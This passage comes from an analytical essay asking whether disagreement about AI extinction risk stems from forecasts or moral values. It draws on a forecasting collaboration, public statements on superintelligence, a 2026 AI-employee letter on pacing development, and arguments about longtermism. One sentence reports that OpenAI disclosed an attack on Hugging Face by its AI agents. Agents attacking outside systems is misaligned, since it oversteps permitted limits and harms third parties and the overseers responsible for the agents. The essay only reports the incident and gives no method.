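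Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that people often leave their values unstated. The models had to fill in 42.5% of the evaluative premises, but the comparison included these. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which is reassuring about the extraction but less so about how the models then sorted the disagreements. The guests of one podcast are also not typical of the public, or even of AI experts.

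More importantly, these guests were mostly arguing about how dangerous AI is. The premises of the danger argument are nearly all predictions, so we should expect the guests to disagree mainly about predictions. We can't learn from this result why people who agree about the danger would rank it differently against malaria.

In the podcast data, values may matter more once people discuss what to do. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Of their four root disagreements, two were about cause and effect, such as whether the gains will spread widely, and two were about values, such as whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent government action. For job losses overall, however, only 7% of root disagreements were about values.

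The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to resolve such disagreements. In 2023 the institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. The groups read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried group spent a median of 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

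Both the worried group and the sceptics thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They disagreed about whether such systems would develop goals that led to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The median date by which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps.

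Koçak and colleagues cite this project as independent evidence that the disagreement isn't primarily moral. The project gives them some support, but none of the four explanations its organizers tested involved moral values. The organizers also asked participants to look for forecasting questions that would change their minds, which gave people little reason to discuss ethics. And the worried group came through Open Philanthropy staff and the effective altruism community, so the two groups may well have differed in their moral views as well as their forecasts.

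A gap this large in the forecasts would matter under any moral theory. The example programme would cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points, which is a twelfth of the sceptics' estimate but only one part in 2,000 of the worried group's. A sceptic could reject the programme simply by doubting that any $10 billion project would remove so large a share of a danger. Many of the sceptics still found their own estimates worryingly high.

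### What the signatories agreed to

Public statements show that people with very different outlooks can support action on AI, but most of these statements don't go as far as the priority argument. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company executives signed a one-sentence statement on AI risk. Swoboda and colleagues note that politicians, philanthropists and members of civil society signed it too. The statement, quoted by Hoes and Gilardi, calls for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". This makes AI one priority among several without ranking it first, and the statement gives no reason why extinction would be bad.

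The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence is stronger. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed. The preamble, reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, lists economic obsolescence, lost freedom and dignity, threats to national security and, last, extinction.

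*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists several religious leaders among this statement's supporters, including the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the papal adviser on AI, Paolo Benanti. Moore calls building superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral", which suggests he objects to more than the expected harm. Kim wants "morally informed parameters" so that AI can relieve suffering without escaping human control.

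Among the other signatories, the former Irish president Mary Robinson appeals to human rights and dignity, and Mark Beall warns of hubris. None of these people mentions the number of future lives. Their stated reasons don't depend on utilitarianism, though someone who is religious or believes in human rights could still be a utilitarian.

The institute published a poll of Americans alongside the statement. Hardin reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation and 5% supported the current unregulated development. A commenter on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) describes the 64% as wanting proof, but that is a much stricter condition than scientific agreement.

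The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He apparently subtracted the 5% from 100%, which would count undecided people as opponents. The reported answers show support for caution, but not what people would give up for it or how they would rank AI against healthcare.

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter from July 2026, warns that companies may soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for humans to control. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development. The 1,224 signatories were employees of leading AI companies and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

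The letter came shortly after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but it doesn't ask for a slowdown now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said they didn't want a pause. She reports that, according to experts, a company can't credibly slow down alone because less cautious rivals would overtake it. A person could accept this argument without any view about future generations, just as a fisherman can want a limit on everyone's catch.

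*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, collects the employees' comments, which vary a good deal. Leo Gao of OpenAI says we must coordinate "to survive". His colleague Jason Wolfe wants democratic decisions about the pace of progress. Another OpenAI employee opposes stopping and hopes for a galaxy shared with many superintelligences, but thinks coordination could reduce the risk of unlikely disasters. Nobody quoted there calculates the value of future lives.

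According to an early count that thezvi reproduces, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google and DeepMind's. Colleagues who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter or not heard about it in time.

### Why stated reasons may mislead

Signing a letter is much easier than acting on a ranking of causes. A bishop could sign every statement open to him and still give all his spare money to famine relief. An AI researcher could sign because she fears extinction, because she wants time to make her own work safer, or because a slowdown would restrain her company's rivals.

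A statement's wording can also hide disagreement among the people who sign it. The blogger thezvi praises the July letter for letting people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares complains that its phrase "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or machines replacing humanity.

Advocates may also leave out longtermist reasons on purpose. Herd (2024), in *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*, argues that people barely care about possibilities even twenty years away, so arguments about AI risk should focus on the near term. He has found that people who deny AI would kill anyone often believe that human-level AI won't arrive in their lifetimes. On his account, a person can seem to reject the argument that AI is dangerous when they actually disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. The date matters to them partly because they don't worry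 about what happens after they die, which is closer to a moral view than a prediction.

Herd also wrote that utilitarianism "pretty clearly implies longtermism". A commenter replied that this depends on the discount rate. Herd's advice doesn't depend on who is right, because he thinks most people aren't utilitarians either. But Herd may underestimate the public, since in Schubert's surveys a short reminder about the long term roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad.

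If advocates follow Herd's advice, their statements will leave out future generations even when concern for them is the motive. We therefore can't conclude from the public letters that longtermism plays little part in the concern about AI. We also can't assume that the stated reasons are insincere, because people who don't want to die have an obvious reason to say so.

An experiment could separate these motives better than a letter can. Researchers could ask AI safety workers and members of the public to divide $10 billion between the example programme and malaria medicine, after telling half of them that humanity will die out peacefully in 200 years whatever we do. If 20 billion people are born in that time, 28 billion lives are at stake, including the 8 billion people alive today. For a total utilitarian, the programme's cost per life then rises from one cent to about $3,600, roughly the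 same as for malaria medicine. For someone who counts only people alive today, it stays at $12,500. Participants who moved most of their money to malaria after hearing about the 200-year limit would show that they had cared about the distant future, whatever reasons they gave in public.
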